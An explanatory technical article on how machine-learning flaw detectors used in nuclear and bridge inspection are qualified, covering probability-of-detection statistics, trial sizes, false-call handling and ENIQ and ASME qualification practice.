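# Qualifying machine learning that inspects and certifies safety-critical systems

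## What an inspection must prove and where machine learning enters

Nondestructive testing (NDT), which some engineers call nondestructive examination or evaluation (NDE), looks for cracks, corrosion and other flaws in a component without damaging it. Operators of reactors, aircraft and pipelines depend on it because many of the flaws that matter lie inside metal or in places that nobody can reach. An inspection usually produces a signal rather than a direct view of the flaw, and somebody has to decide whether the signal comes from a flaw or from something harmless, such as the edge of a weld. Where a wrong decision could be dangerous or expensive, regulators and owners may require qualification, which means showing before use that an inspection system can do a stated job to a stated standard. Machine-learning models now help classify these signals, so qualification has to cover them too.

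Inspectors choose a method to suit the material and the flaw. In ultrasonic testing, a probe sends high-frequency sound into the metal, and the echoes show where cracks and boundaries lie. In eddy-current testing, a coil induces circulating currents near the surface of a conductor, and a crack diverts them and changes the coil's electrical response. Nuclear plants use this method on the thin tubes of steam generators. Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) note that automated analysis already supports the human inspectors there. Radiography passes X-rays or gamma rays through a part onto film or a detector. It shows cavities well, but a tight crack lying across the beam may leave almost no trace. Visual inspection, by eye or camera, covers only the surface. In magnetic flux leakage testing, a tool magnetises a steel wall, and sensors detect the field that escapes where corrosion has thinned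 the metal. This method suits tools that travel inside pipelines.

### Reactor vessel head penetrations

The vessel head is the thick steel lid of a pressurised water reactor. It has 60 to 80 openings, called penetrations, for metal tubes that let operators control the nuclear reaction. Many of these tubes were made from a nickel alloy that can crack under stress in hot reactor water. EPRI Journal (2026) reports that failures in the 2000s led regulators to order faster inspections of such parts. The journal's publisher, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), is a non-profit that has developed a machine-learning tool for these inspections.

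The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a process in which one team collects the data and a separate team of analysts interprets the images afterwards. During collection, a drive mechanism moves the ultrasonic probe while an encoder records its position. Head inspections commonly use time-of-flight diffraction, in which one transducer sends sound and a second receives it. Some of the sound, called the lateral wave, travels directly between the two just below the surface. The tips of a crack scatter a fainter signal, which appears on the screen as an arc. Analysts look for arcs and for breaks in the lateral wave.

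EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) puts the record for one head at the equivalent of four miles of data, in which the signs of a flaw may occupy a quarter of an inch, or about one part in a million. The article also cites an estimate of 90 minutes to review a single penetration. At that rate, reading the data for a head with 78 penetrations once takes 117 hours, and analysts work in shifts around the clock while the reactor is idle.

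### Hits, misses and false calls

An inspection produces a hit when it reports a flaw that exists, a miss when it fails to report one, and a false call when it reports a flaw that isn't there. False calls cost money because analysts look again, the crew may repeat the scan, and at worst the plant repairs sound metal. But the second look usually exposes the mistake. After a miss, nothing prompts a second look, and the component returns to service with a crack that may grow until the next inspection.

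The NRC's *Shearon Harris Nuclear Plant* (2013) documents a miss of this kind at a reactor in North Carolina. In spring 2012, analysts reading the head data found flaws in four nozzles (penetration tubes) but missed one in a fifth, nozzle 49. A year later, the owner asked EPRI to review the old data ahead of the next outage. EPRI's reviewers found a flaw 0.26 inches long in that nozzle, and the plant shut down within two days for repair. The crack reached about a quarter of the way through the tube wall. At least two examiners fully qualified for the procedure had reviewed all the data in 2012, and senior examiners interviewed by the NRC agreed that the flaw was visible in it. After an investigation, the owner concluded that the likely cause was time pressure or weak oversight. The owner also found that working conditions were cramped and noisy, and that one analyst had worked 24 days without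 a day off and the other 17.

The consequences were small. Nothing had leaked, and the NRC's *Harris Special Inspection Question & Answers* (2013) described the worst case as a leak that the plant's safety systems could handle. Misses can have more serious consequences. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, workers discovered in 2002 that leaking reactor water had corroded a cavity into the reactor vessel head.

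False calls still matter. A detector that flagged every line of data would never miss a flaw but would save no work, and analysts who have dismissed hundreds of false calls may dismiss a real flaw.

### What qualification covers

The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), driven by nuclear utilities, publishes the framework that European countries adapt to their own rules. ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) treats an inspection system as equipment, procedure and personnel together. For a reactor head, the equipment includes the probe, its drive and the software. The procedure includes calibration, scan spacing and the steps an analyst follows to reach a decision. The personnel collect and read the data. Qualification may have to assess all three, through a written technical case, trials on test pieces, or both.

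Shearon Harris shows why the people belong in that list. The equipment recorded the crack and the procedure was qualified, yet the inspection failed. The analysts had also passed their qualification, which shows its limits. ENIQ accepts that qualification alone cannot assure how people will perform during an actual inspection, and adds audits, repeat inspections and freedom from excessive time pressure.

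Qualifying a system differs from certifying a person and from regulatory approval. Certifying a person, for instance under the international standard ISO 9712, attests to general competence in a method. Job-specific qualification tests whether people, equipment and procedure can find particular flaws in a particular component. The regulator uses the qualification certificate as supporting evidence, but the certificate is not itself approval of the inspection. The meanings of these terms also vary by industry. In European aerospace, "approval" means an employer's written statement about an individual, according to a standard published by BSI, the British standards body.

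Approving a component is a separate judgement about whether it may stay in service. Engineers may accept some cracks after evaluation and reject others outright. At Shearon Harris in 2012, the analysts correctly found the flaws in the other four nozzles, but the owner judged them by a depth limit. It overlooked a rule that allows no linear surface flaw of any size in that type of weld. It therefore failed to file a required report, and the NRC recorded a low-level violation without a formal citation. Better detection, by a person or a model, would not have prevented the owner's error.

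### How a detector learns

Most proposed detectors use supervised learning. Developers collect signals and label each one with whether it contains a flaw and, if so, the flaw's position and type. They feed the signals through a model, often a neural network, whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss function measures how far each output is from its label, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the model can give useful outputs for signals that were not in the training set.

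A model may fit its training examples closely but do badly on new flaws, which is called overfitting. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (Recommended Practice 13, 2021) therefore separates three sets of data. Developers train the model on the first and test it on the second, while the qualification body controls the third and uses it only for qualification.

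Flaws are rare, so labelled examples are scarce. For its reactor-head detector, EPRI used field data from retired vessels, inspections of heads before they entered service, and mock-ups, which are copies of real components containing known flaws. All the flaws in those data ran along the tube. To cover cracks running around the tube, the developers inserted flaw signals, called virtual flaws, into recorded data. The detector's performance on those cracks therefore depends partly on how closely the inserted signals match real ones.

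The detector computes a score for each stretch of data and flags the stretch if the score crosses a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches fainter flaws but produces more false calls. In a field trial in early 2022, EPRI ran its detector on data from 78 penetrations alongside the ordinary inspection. The detector flagged about 2% of the volume, cutting 4.4 miles of data to 463 feet. More than half the flags marked weld effects or mechanical marks that an analyst needed to judge, and only about 13% had no identifiable cause in the tube. The results matched those of the qualified inspectors, which is encouraging, but the detector and the inspectors could both have missed the same flaw.

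Freezing a model means ending its learning. The developers fix every parameter and number the version, and from then on the same data always give the same output. In the 2022 trial, the detector at first flagged about 5% of the data because it kept reacting to a harmless condition at the end of the tubes. The team retrained it on site with three files from the previous outage, and the rate fell to 2%. According to EPRI, any change to a frozen version invalidates its qualification, so a qualification of the earlier version would not have covered the retrained one. To let learning continue, ENIQ suggests training a second model in parallel on new inspection data and using its results only once it has been qualified as the next version.

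A frozen model can still meet data that differ from its training or test data, for example because a plant scans with a different setup. Engineers call this distribution shift. EPRI gave its detector records from a US plant where analysts had overlooked or misjudged flaws over several inspections, most of them made with a setup that was rare in the training data. The detector flagged every flawed region, but it also flagged 13% of the volume. ENIQ therefore recommends monitoring the false-call rate, where falling performance should appear first because there is far more sound metal than flawed metal. However, a shift that made cracks look more like sound metal could increase misses without changing the false-call rate.

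### Four roles for a model

How much a model's errors matter depends on where it sits in the analysis. Recommended Practice 13 distinguishes four positions.

A model can serve as a check after human analysts have read all the data in the usual way. It screens the same data independently, and the analysts remain responsible for missed flaws, just as they would be without it. ENIQ raises the argument that such a model could therefore go without qualification, but doubts it because analysts may read the data differently if they know the model's results or expect to.

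When the model is used as an aid during human analysis, it marks suspicious areas, and the analyst still reviews the complete record. The analyst can remain responsible, but ENIQ requires qualification because the marks influence what the analyst does. The unmarked areas may matter most, because the analyst may assume they are sound. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes how people reviewing safety documents can take the absence of a warning from a system as evidence that nothing is wrong, when it may reflect only gaps in the system's training. An analyst on a night shift could easily make the same mistake after a long stretch of clean data.

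When a model is used as a screen, analysts review the regions it flags and need not open the rest. The analysts are responsible for their judgement of the flagged regions, while ENIQ describes the model as taking over responsibility for the unflagged ones. But a regulator cannot hold a model accountable. In European practice the plant operator is responsible for the adequacy of its inspections, so the operator is responsible if the model misses a flaw and no analyst sees it. The Swedish plant Ringhals began using a model as a screen in 2025.

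In fully autonomous analysis, no human reads the inspection data, so qualification must cover everything an analyst would have done: detecting flaws, locating them, identifying their type and measuring their size. The operator is still responsible for the outcome. EPRI Journal reports that full autonomy would need substantial further evidence and changes in regulation.

Whether the model works before or after the analyst affects how many flaws they find. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst finds 95% of flaws, a model flags 98%, and their errors are unrelated. If the model checks the data after the analyst and someone follows up every flag, they miss one flaw in a thousand (0.05 × 0.02). If the model screens the data first and the analyst reviews only what it flags, they find 93% (0.98 × 0.95), fewer than the analyst alone. Screening improves on the unaided analyst only if relief from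 tedium raises the analyst's own detection rate above about 97%. EPRI expects less fatigue and distraction to raise that rate, which is a reasonable hope but needs separate evidence.

ENIQ concludes that qualification is necessary "no matter how a ML model is used". But EPRI lists uses that it says need no qualification, including helping a utility review its contractor's results and familiarising examiners with a component just before they inspect it. The first use is not part of the credited inspection, and the case for exempting it is fairly good as long as nobody relies on the model to catch what the contractor missed. The second is harder to reconcile with ENIQ's reasoning, since examiners who have just studied a model's flags from the previous outage may be influenced by them during the next inspection.

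ENIQ's general methodology declares a procedure unsuitable for qualification if it does not describe the decision steps in full, because the result could then depend too much on one expert's experience. Nobody can describe a neural network's decision steps that way. Recommended Practice 13 therefore treats the frozen model as versioned software and relies more on experiment than on physical reasoning. This leaves open what evidence is needed to trust a learned system to carry out inspections.

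## How probability of detection is measured and how much a trial can prove

Probability of detection (POD) is the chance that an inspection finds a flaw of a given size. Engineers estimate it by inspecting specimens with flaws of known size and fitting a curve to the results. The estimate assumes a flaw is present and averages over everything besides flaw size that affects the signal, such as a crack's orientation or roughness. According to *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026), finding a realistic spread for those factors is one of the hardest parts of a POD study.

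The usual reference for measuring probability of detection is the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), which engineers cite as MIL-HDBK-1823A. It is guidance, not a requirement, and covers everything from making specimens to fitting curves. ASTM, a standards organisation, publishes narrower standards for each kind of data. The formulas are the same whether a person or a neural network makes the decision, but their assumptions come from experience with physical signals and human inspectors.

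### Curves from hits and misses

Many inspections yield only a hit or a miss for each flaw. POD must stay between 0 and 1, so a straight line against flaw size will not do. Statisticians work instead with the odds of detection, POD/(1 − POD), whose logarithm can take any value. The standard model makes the log-odds a straight line in the logarithm of flaw size, a:

ln[POD / (1 − POD)] = b₀ + b₁ ln a

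Solving for POD gives an S-shaped curve:

POD(a) = 1 / [1 + exp(−b₀ − b₁ ln a)]

The analyst chooses b₀ and b₁ by maximum likelihood. For any pair of values, the probability of the observed result is POD(a) for a flaw that the inspection found and 1 − POD(a) for one it missed. Software multiplies these probabilities and adjusts b₀ and b₁ until the product is as large as possible.

Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, applied this model to a deep-learning detector. They started with 6,163 photographs that inspectors had taken on routine visits to steel bridges. In 239 of them, the inspectors' marks on the steel showed the crack's length. The team kept these out of training and used them to estimate POD. The network draws boxes around suspected cracks and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. With length in millimetres,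 the fit was b₀ = −1.890 and b₁ = 0.858. The fitted POD is 52% for a 10 mm crack and 81% for a 50 mm crack, and each doubling of length multiplies the odds of detection by about 1.8.

The software cannot fit a curve if the inspection finds every flaw, or finds all those above some size and none below it, because the product keeps growing as the parameters grow and no pair is best. ASTM's hit/miss standard, E2862, rules out a curve in both cases, as Meyer and Holmes (2022) note in *Guidance for Performing Probability of Detection Analysis for Nuclear Power Component Inspections*, which they wrote at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) for the US nuclear regulator. They describe an exercise in which some teams' results split sharply by size, probably because the teams applied a rigid threshold. A frozen network also applies a rigid threshold, so its developers may meet the same problem,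 especially on artificial flaws that differ in little but size.

### Curves from signal strength

An ultrasonic echo or an eddy-current response has a strength as well as a yes-or-no outcome. Writing â for the signal, the standard model is another straight line, this time with scatter:

ln â = c₀ + c₁ ln a + e

Here e is random noise that follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The inspector reports a flaw when â exceeds a decision threshold T, so POD is the chance that the right-hand side exceeds ln T:

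POD(a) = Φ[(c₀ + c₁ ln a − ln T) / s]

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. When the typical signal for a flaw equals the threshold, the term in brackets is zero and POD is 50%. ASTM E3023, the standard for signal data, links the decision threshold to the flaw size that an inspection detects 50% of the time.

Suppose a crack's signal is proportional to its depth, typically 20 units per millimetre, and s is 0.3. With a threshold of 40 units, the inspection finds half of the 2 mm cracks and 90% of the 2.9 mm cracks. Halving the threshold halves the crack depths at which it achieves those detection rates. But sound metal also produces signals. If these are typically 10 units, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, halving the threshold raises the chance of a false call at any one spot from 0.3% to 8%. Statistical Engineering's *mh1823 Algorithms*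 documents the handbook's software, which plots this trade-off alongside the POD curve.

Signal strengths hold more information than hits and misses, so studies that record them need fewer flaws. The handbook recommends at least 40 flawed sites for signal data and 60 for hit/miss data, and notes that 120 would give a much more precise hit/miss curve. The signal model requires scatter that follows a normal distribution, and a network's confidence scores may not meet that requirement. Kompanets and colleagues found that the scatter in their scores was not normal, so they reduced the scores to hits and misses and lost the advantage of needing fewer flaws.

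### Reading a90 and a90/95 off a curve

The flaw size at which the fitted POD curve reaches 90% is called a90. In the hit/miss model, the log-odds at 90% are ln 9, or 2.197, so a90 = exp[(2.197 − b₀)/b₁]. For the bridge detector, this gives about 117 mm.

That figure is an estimate, and another set of cracks would have given a different one. Analysts therefore draw a lower confidence line beneath the curve. At each crack size, they take the estimated log-odds of detection, subtract a multiple of its standard error, and convert the result back to a probability. The lower line reaches 90% at a larger crack size, called a90/95. A procedure for finding a90/95 should give a value at or above the true a90 in 95% of repeated studies. The lower line is closer to the curve when the study includes more cracks. If there are very few cracks, the lower line may never reach 90%, and analysts then cannot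 report an a90/95.

Studies draw the lower line in different ways. A one-sided 95% bound at a single size subtracts 1.645 standard errors, while Meyer and Holmes describe a two-sided band that uses 1.96. Kompanets and colleagues drew a still wider band, meant to contain the whole curve at once, and did not report an a90/95. Anyone comparing a90/95 values across studies has to check which method each study used.

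Kompanets and colleagues compared their network's curve with two curves for human inspectors. One, from the classification society DNV GL, combines data with expert opinion and reaches a 90% probability of detection at a crack length of 372 mm. The other, from a 2019 trial of bridge inspectors by Campbell and colleagues, reaches 90% at about 139 mm, just beyond the longest crack in that trial. On these figures, the network does better than inspectors on cracks up to about 150 mm. For longer cracks, its curve falls between the two human curves.

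A confidence line describes uncertainty about an average, not how much inspectors differ. Meyer and Holmes warn that an average over many teams overstates what the weaker teams can do. They cite a proposal to base safety analyses on the curve that 95% of teams would match or beat. A frozen model avoids differences between people, but its performance may still vary from plant to plant, and an average over plants would hide that variation.

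### How many flaws a trial needs

A trial can also test one flaw size, or one narrow class of flaws, without fitting a curve. A detector with a true POD of 90% has a probability of 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047, of finding 29 independent flaws in a row, and a weaker detector has a smaller one. If a detector finds all 29, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that its POD is at least 90%. Twenty-eight flaws are too few, because 0.9²⁸ is about 0.052, which is above the 0.05 that 95% confidence allows.

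Allowing one miss makes the trial longer. A detector with a POD of 90% makes no more than one miss in n flaws with probability

0.9ⁿ + n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

This comes to 0.052 for 45 flaws and 0.048 for 46, so the trial needs 46. The tester must choose the rule beforehand. If the tester starts with 29 flaws and adds 17 more after a single miss, a detector with a POD of exactly 90% gets two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 4.7% to 7.2%. Retraining a network after a failure and testing it again on the same flaws is worse, because the developers now know which flaws it missed.

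The same calculation gives the number of flaws for stronger claims, all at 95% confidence:

| POD to demonstrate | Flaws needed with no miss | Flaws needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |
| At least 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

If a trial has no misses, the number of flaws needed to rule out a given miss rate is roughly three divided by that rate. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 independent flaws, all of them detected. According to Meyer and Holmes, the largest source of POD data for nuclear components is the US industry's qualification programme, and EPRI has fitted logistic curves to its data. For one category of pipe weld, the programme has 1,675 attempts to find cracks running around the pipe, including repeated attempts at the same crack. No practical set of mock-ups could support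 a claim that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Good detectors often fail short trials. A detector with a true POD of 95% finds all 29 flaws in a 29-flaw trial only 23% of the time, and one with a true POD of 98% does so 56% of the time. Passing supports only the claim of 90% POD, even if the detector's true POD is higher.

NASA uses this single-size trial to test a particular inspector using a particular method at a fixed signal threshold. In addition to the POD requirement, NASA recommends showing, also with 95% confidence, that the probability of a false call is below 1%. By the same arithmetic, this requires inspecting 299 unflawed sites without a false call.

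Fitting a curve requires fewer specimens, because 60 flaws spread over many sizes can yield a POD estimate for every size, whereas the single-size trial needs 29 flaws at each. This reduction depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The handbook advises putting most flaws where POD rises steeply and warns that studies tend to include too many large flaws, which are easier to make. *Derivation and use of probability of detection curves in the nuclear industry* reports that European nuclear plants nevertheless use such curves less than aviation does, mainly because it is hard to obtain enough realistic flaws.

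### False calls when flaws are rare

A study measures POD only on flawed specimens, so it also has to report false calls. A detector that flags everything would have a POD of 100% at every flaw size and pass any of the trials above, even though it saves no work.

Low false-call rates can still produce a great many false calls. Take an inspection record of 10,000 data windows, two of which contain flaws, and a detector that flags 3% of the windows. The analyst receives 300 flags. Even if the detector has caught both flaws, 298 of the flags are false, and the chance that any given flag marks a flaw is 0.7%. Statistical Engineering's *Bayesian NDE* works through a similar question with Bayes's theorem:

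P(flaw | flag) = P(flag | flaw) × P(flaw) / P(flag)

In the example, the share of flags that are correct is 1 × 0.0002 / 0.03, or about 0.7%. This share depends heavily on how rare flaws are. If half the windows in a test set contained flaws, a detector with the same POD and a similar false-call rate would be correct in about 97% of its flags.

The share of unflagged windows that are sound can also mislead. All 9,700 are sound if the detector finds both flaws, and 99.98% are sound if it misses both, so a developer could truthfully advertise 99.98% for a detector that never finds a flaw. Overall accuracy misleads in the same way, since a program that flagged nothing would classify about 9,998 of every 10,000 windows correctly. Only a test with enough real flaws can distinguish a good detector from a useless one.

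In the bridge study, Kompanets and colleagues set a very low threshold of 0.01 because missing a crack is worse than making an unnecessary check. At that setting, the detector missed 10% of the cracks and produced false detections in 20% of the images. All 239 images contained a crack, so the 20% doesn't measure the false-call rate on sound steel, which would make up almost all the pictures in a drone survey.

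### Where machine learning strains the assumptions

Both standard models assume that larger flaws are easier to find. This isn't always true even in conventional testing. In time-of-flight diffraction, an analyst may mistake the tip of a deep crack for a manufacturing defect if no other sign of the crack appears. A network may also miss long cracks if they were rare in its training data. Kompanets and colleagues suggest that their network may treat a crack longer than 300 mm as background. A curve that can only rise with flaw size can't show a drop in detection for larger flaws. ASTM's hit/miss standard calls for analysts to compare the curve with the raw detection rates in each size range, which can reveal the drop if the ranges contain enough flaws.

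The trials must also be independent, and altered copies of one flaw are not new flaws. When ten teams each examine the same ten flaws, their judgements differ, so analysts usually count 100 observations, although these still represent only ten flaws. A frozen model that reads the same ten files ten times gives identical answers, so this counts as only ten observations. Shifting, rescaling or adding noise to a recorded signal may change the model's answers a little, but they remain closely related. Suppose a developer makes 3,000 test signals from 30 real cracks and the detector finds them all. This result would support a POD of 99.9% if the copies were fully independent, but only about 90% if the detector always found or missed all copies of a crack together. The POD that the result supports lies between these two figures, but the test can't determine where.

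Kompanets and colleagues faced this when they estimated separate curves for different image resolutions. Some groups had fewer than 60 images, so the team made two lower-resolution copies of every photograph. This is a fair way to study how a poorer camera would affect detection of the same cracks. But the copies add no new cracks, so confidence limits that treated them as new evidence would be too narrow.

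The flaws in a trial should also resemble those found in real inspections. Meyer and Holmes describe an exercise in which twelve teams searched digital records containing 66 virtual flaws, more than the handbook's minimum of 60. The organisers had made all 66 by altering signals from a few real cracks. The resulting POD was much higher than in an earlier blind trial on similar welds, and Meyer and Holmes judged it unrealistic. One likely reason is that the operators who recorded the original signals knew where the cracks were and could tune their equipment to show them more clearly than they would in a real inspection.

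The bridge images have a similar weakness. Each shows a crack that an inspector had already found, photographed and marked, sometimes after scraping off the paint at its tips, so the test includes no cracks that inspectors had overlooked. The network may also have learned to respond to the marks, since some of its training images contained them. In the human trial by Campbell and colleagues, inspectors had to find the cracks themselves. The network's apparent advantage on short cracks may therefore shrink when the cracks are unmarked and the photographer doesn't know where they are.

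Whether the network detects a crack also depends on image resolution, not just crack length. When Kompanets and colleagues added resolution to their model, the fit improved far more than chance would explain. The resulting formula gives an a90 of about 20 mm at 17 pixels per millimetre and about 370 mm at 1.5. The single figure of 117 mm describes the mixture of resolutions in those 239 photographs, so an operator whose drone flies further from the steel should expect a higher figure.

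A POD curve holds for one threshold. Developers of a learned detector can change the threshold in seconds, and retraining changes the scores even if the threshold stays the same. The version of EPRI's reactor-head detector that the team retrained on site would therefore have needed a new curve. Developers should also choose the threshold using different flaws from those in the final test. Kompanets and colleagues appear to have used the same 239 images for both, which tends to make a detector look better than it is.

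### Filling the gaps with simulation

Model-assisted POD replaces some physical specimens with calculation. Engineers simulate the signals from flaws of many sizes, shapes and orientations, add realistic noise, and run the inspection's decision rule on the results. They then check the simulation against a smaller number of real specimens. *Review of Literature for Model Assisted Probability of Detection* (Meyer, Lareau and colleagues, 2014) surveyed such methods for the US Department of Energy.

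Simulation is most useful for varying one factor at a time. An engineer can tilt a simulated crack by one degree and repeat the calculation, whereas a physical test would need a new specimen. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) extends the approach to people who read images, and proposes also using the simulated images to train and test machine-learning screeners. The paper also discusses quantile POD, which describes how POD varies among flaws of the same size instead of averaging over them. An average can hide the poorly detected flaws, which matter most for safety.

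Using one simulator for both training and testing can overstate how well a network detects real cracks. The network may learn some regularity that the simulator introduces and real metal lacks, and it would then do well on any number of further cracks from the same simulator. Developers simulate cracks because real specimens are expensive, but the final test of a learned detector still needs real flaws that were not used to build or adjust the simulator.

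### Putting false calls into the fit

Nuclear studies usually have few small flaws, which leaves the lower end of the curve uncertain. PNNL has dealt with this by treating sound metal as flaws of zero depth, with each false call counting as a detection. That requires dividing the sound metal into imaginary units. If false calls occur at random at an average rate λ per millimetre, the chance of at least one in a unit of length L is

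false-call probability = 1 − exp(−λL)

In one eddy-current inspection, the team made one false call in 2,471.5 mm of sound weld. With 25 mm units the probability is 1.0%, and with 100 mm units it is 4.0%. PNNL used 25 mm units in one international trial, while an earlier trial had used 100 mm. Meyer and Holmes found that this choice noticeably changed the fitted curves. (The method works only when the model uses flaw depth itself, because zero has no logarithm.)

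Including the false calls generally lowers the curve for small flaws, raises it for large ones and narrows the confidence band. ASTM's E2862 forbids the practice. Defenders of the ban argue that a false call is a response to something else in the metal, such as an irregular grain structure, and doesn't measure how well the inspection detects cracks. Meyer and Holmes reply that if POD means the chance of any indication at a flaw's location, then some apparent hits on real flaws are also accidents, and the false-call rate estimates how often they happen. They advise anyone who uses the method to justify the unit length and publish the curve both with and without the false calls.

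ASTM's rule matters more for machine learning because a developer can easily run a network over millions of windows of sound metal, while real flaws may number a few dozen. If all those windows enter the fit, they fix the lower end of the curve very precisely, and the assumed S-shape extends much of that precision to large flaws, even though the network has been tested on few of them. The confidence band would then be narrow more because of the formula than because of the evidence. Reporting the false-call rate separately avoids this.

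Analysts have added artificial data points to help a fit converge or to correct curves that gave an unrealistically high POD at zero depth, in one case by placing 20 artificial misses there. Meyer and Holmes accept the technique if the analyst explains each choice and shows its effect. In the virtual-flaw exercise, three organisations analysed the same results but treated false calls and artificial points differently, and they obtained three different curves.

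### Counting a written case as trials

European nuclear qualification combines a small number of trials with a technical justification, which is a written argument, based on physics, modelling and experiments, that the inspection will work. The outcome is normally a qualitative judgement. Gandossi and Simola (2007), in *A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology*, propose a way to calculate a number instead. They ask experts how many successful trials the technical justification is equivalent to, and add that to the number of real trials.

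Their method treats the unknown POD as a quantity with a probability distribution. Before any evidence, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After h hits and m misses, Bayes's theorem turns this into a beta distribution with parameters 1 + h and 1 + m. With no misses, the probability that POD exceeds some value x is

1 − xʰ⁺¹

For 28 hits and x = 0.9, this is 0.953. So the Bayesian calculation needs 28 flaws where the earlier one needed 29, because the flat starting distribution has the same effect as one extra hit.

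In one example, an inspection finds 18 flaws out of 18. From the trials alone, there is a 95% probability that the probability of detection (POD) is at least 85%. If experts value the written case for the inspection at ten successful trials, the total rises to 28 successes, and the POD shown with the same probability rises to 90%. A less convincing case adds little. In another example, the target is a POD of 80%, which would take 13 straight hits without a written case. The experts value the case at ten trials but score it at 93%, so it counts as 9.3 hits and 0.7 misses, and the inspection still needs 11 straight hits. With a slightly lower score, the written case can even increase the number of trials required.

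The method's main benefit is that it makes the judgement explicit, but it gives no objective way to decide whether a written case is worth five trials or ten. Gandossi and Simola also acknowledge that the written case and the trials may not be independent. If engineers misunderstand which cracks are hardest to find, the same error may affect both the written case and the choice of test flaws, and the calculation will still count the two as separate evidence of success. ENIQ later had a qualification body try the approach in two pilot studies and recommended further work to make it more robust.

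Gandossi and Simola also show that detecting deliberately difficult flaws can be stronger evidence than detecting ordinary ones. Under their assumptions, finding 10 out of 10 worst-case flaws is worth about as much as finding 20 out of 20 ordinary ones. This holds only if every other flaw is at least as easy to detect as the worst-case ones. Engineers can often defend that assumption for an ultrasonic echo because they know how a crack's tilt and roughness weaken it. They have no such theory for a network, which may find a faint crack of a familiar kind and miss a strong signal unlike anything in its training data. For a learned detector, engineers can still use a written case to justify the probe, the scan and the quality of the recorded signal, but it should count as far fewer trials for the step from signal to decision.

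## Blind trials and written justification in nuclear inspection

In the United States, nuclear inspectors and their procedures must pass a performance demonstration, a blind trial with fixed pass marks. European qualification bodies instead weigh practical trials together with a written technical justification. In 2021, ENIQ published guidance on adapting the European system to machine learning, while the US industry is still working out how to qualify a machine-learning detector and requalify it after an update.

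### Why the US turned to trials

In 1970, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) first published Section XI, its code for inspecting nuclear plants in service. The code specified how to calibrate ultrasonic equipment, which beam angles to use, how to scan and which signals to record. ASME expected detailed rules to make inspections reliable, according to the NRC's *Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII* (2013), written by researchers at PNNL. But it had adapted the methods from manufacturing, and nobody had tested them on the damage that reactors develop in service.

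Stress corrosion cracks in stainless steel pipes exposed the weakness of this approach. In 1975, leaks from such cracks led the NRC to shut down all boiling water reactors for inspection. Inspectors continued to miss cracks, including large leaking ones at the Nine Mile Point plant in New York. Carl Latiolais, who leads EPRI's performance demonstration work, says in *Building the Future of Nuclear Inspections on a Powerful Legacy* (EPRI Journal, 2026) that regulators in the 1980s "had lost a lot of trust in NDE" and were close to forcing plants to stay shut until their owners repaired or replaced the pipes.

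PNNL first tried better instructions. In the early 1980s, it developed a procedure that used more effective probes and told inspectors to evaluate every signal above the background noise, and it trained teams to use it. In blind tests afterwards, the teams did little better than before. PNNL concluded that no written procedure could describe precisely how to tell a crack from an echo caused by the shape of a weld or the structure of the metal. The rules people apply when they read ultrasonic data, like those neural networks apply, can't be fully written down, but a regulator can still test whether they work.

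In November 1984, the NRC discussed a draft qualification document with the industry, and the industry asked for ASME to write the rules instead. ASME published them in 1989 as Appendix VIII to Section XI. The appendix lets an inspection company choose its own calibration method, for example, as long as the whole system performs well enough in a trial.

US utilities funded the Performance Demonstration Initiative in 1991 to share one testing programme, and chose EPRI to run it. The first candidates qualified in 1994. According to EPRI Journal, the programme's centre in Charlotte, North Carolina, now holds more than 700 mock-ups and has conducted over 20,000 qualifications, covering more than 1,000 people and 100 procedures.

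### The test for stainless steel pipe welds

Appendix VIII has a separate supplement for each kind of component. Supplement 2 covers welds in wrought stainless steel pipes, where inspectors had missed many cracks. The test set must include at least four pipe specimens that span the diameters and wall thicknesses the procedure covers. Every flaw must be a crack, because the machined notches that inspectors use for calibration reflect sound much more strongly than cracks do. At least three-quarters of the flaws must be stress corrosion or thermal fatigue cracks, which tend to give weak echoes. At least half must coincide with features that make interpretation harder, such as an irregular weld root. At least a third must extend through 5% to 30% of the wall, and another third must go deeper. If the procedure is meant for stress corrosion cracks, at least four of the flawed sections must come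 from pipes that have been in service.

The organisers divide each weld into grading units at least 3 inches long, but don't mark them on the pipe. The test must include at least two unflawed units for every flawed one. PNNL found that 1-inch units gave detection and false-call rates that were too low, while 8-inch units gave reasonable rates but would have made the specimens very expensive, so ASME compromised on 3 inches. Because unit length affects these rates, those of a model scored on much smaller windows of data are not comparable with an inspector's.

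The required number of detections and the permitted number of false calls depend on the size of the test. Suppose that a candidate must find at least C of M flaws and may make at most F false calls on N unflawed units. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of passing is

[Σ (M choose k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᵏ, for k from C to M] × [Σ (N choose k) qᵏ(1 − q)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to F]

where p is the candidate's POD and q is the chance of a false call on an unflawed unit. The NRC report uses this formula to compare possible tests. If the pass mark is four flaws out of five, an inspector who finds only half of all flaws passes the detection part about 19% of the time. Raising it to eight out of ten cuts that to about 5%, while an inspector with a POD of 95% still passes 99% of the time. But the same formula gives an inspector with a POD of 70% a 38% chance of passing the larger test.

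The drafting group accepted this imprecision. It considered trials large enough to establish each inspector's POD with a stated confidence, but judged the specimens and testing too expensive. It also meant the trial only as a screening test. A companion appendix requires training and experience, and the trial confirms that the candidate has acquired the necessary skills.

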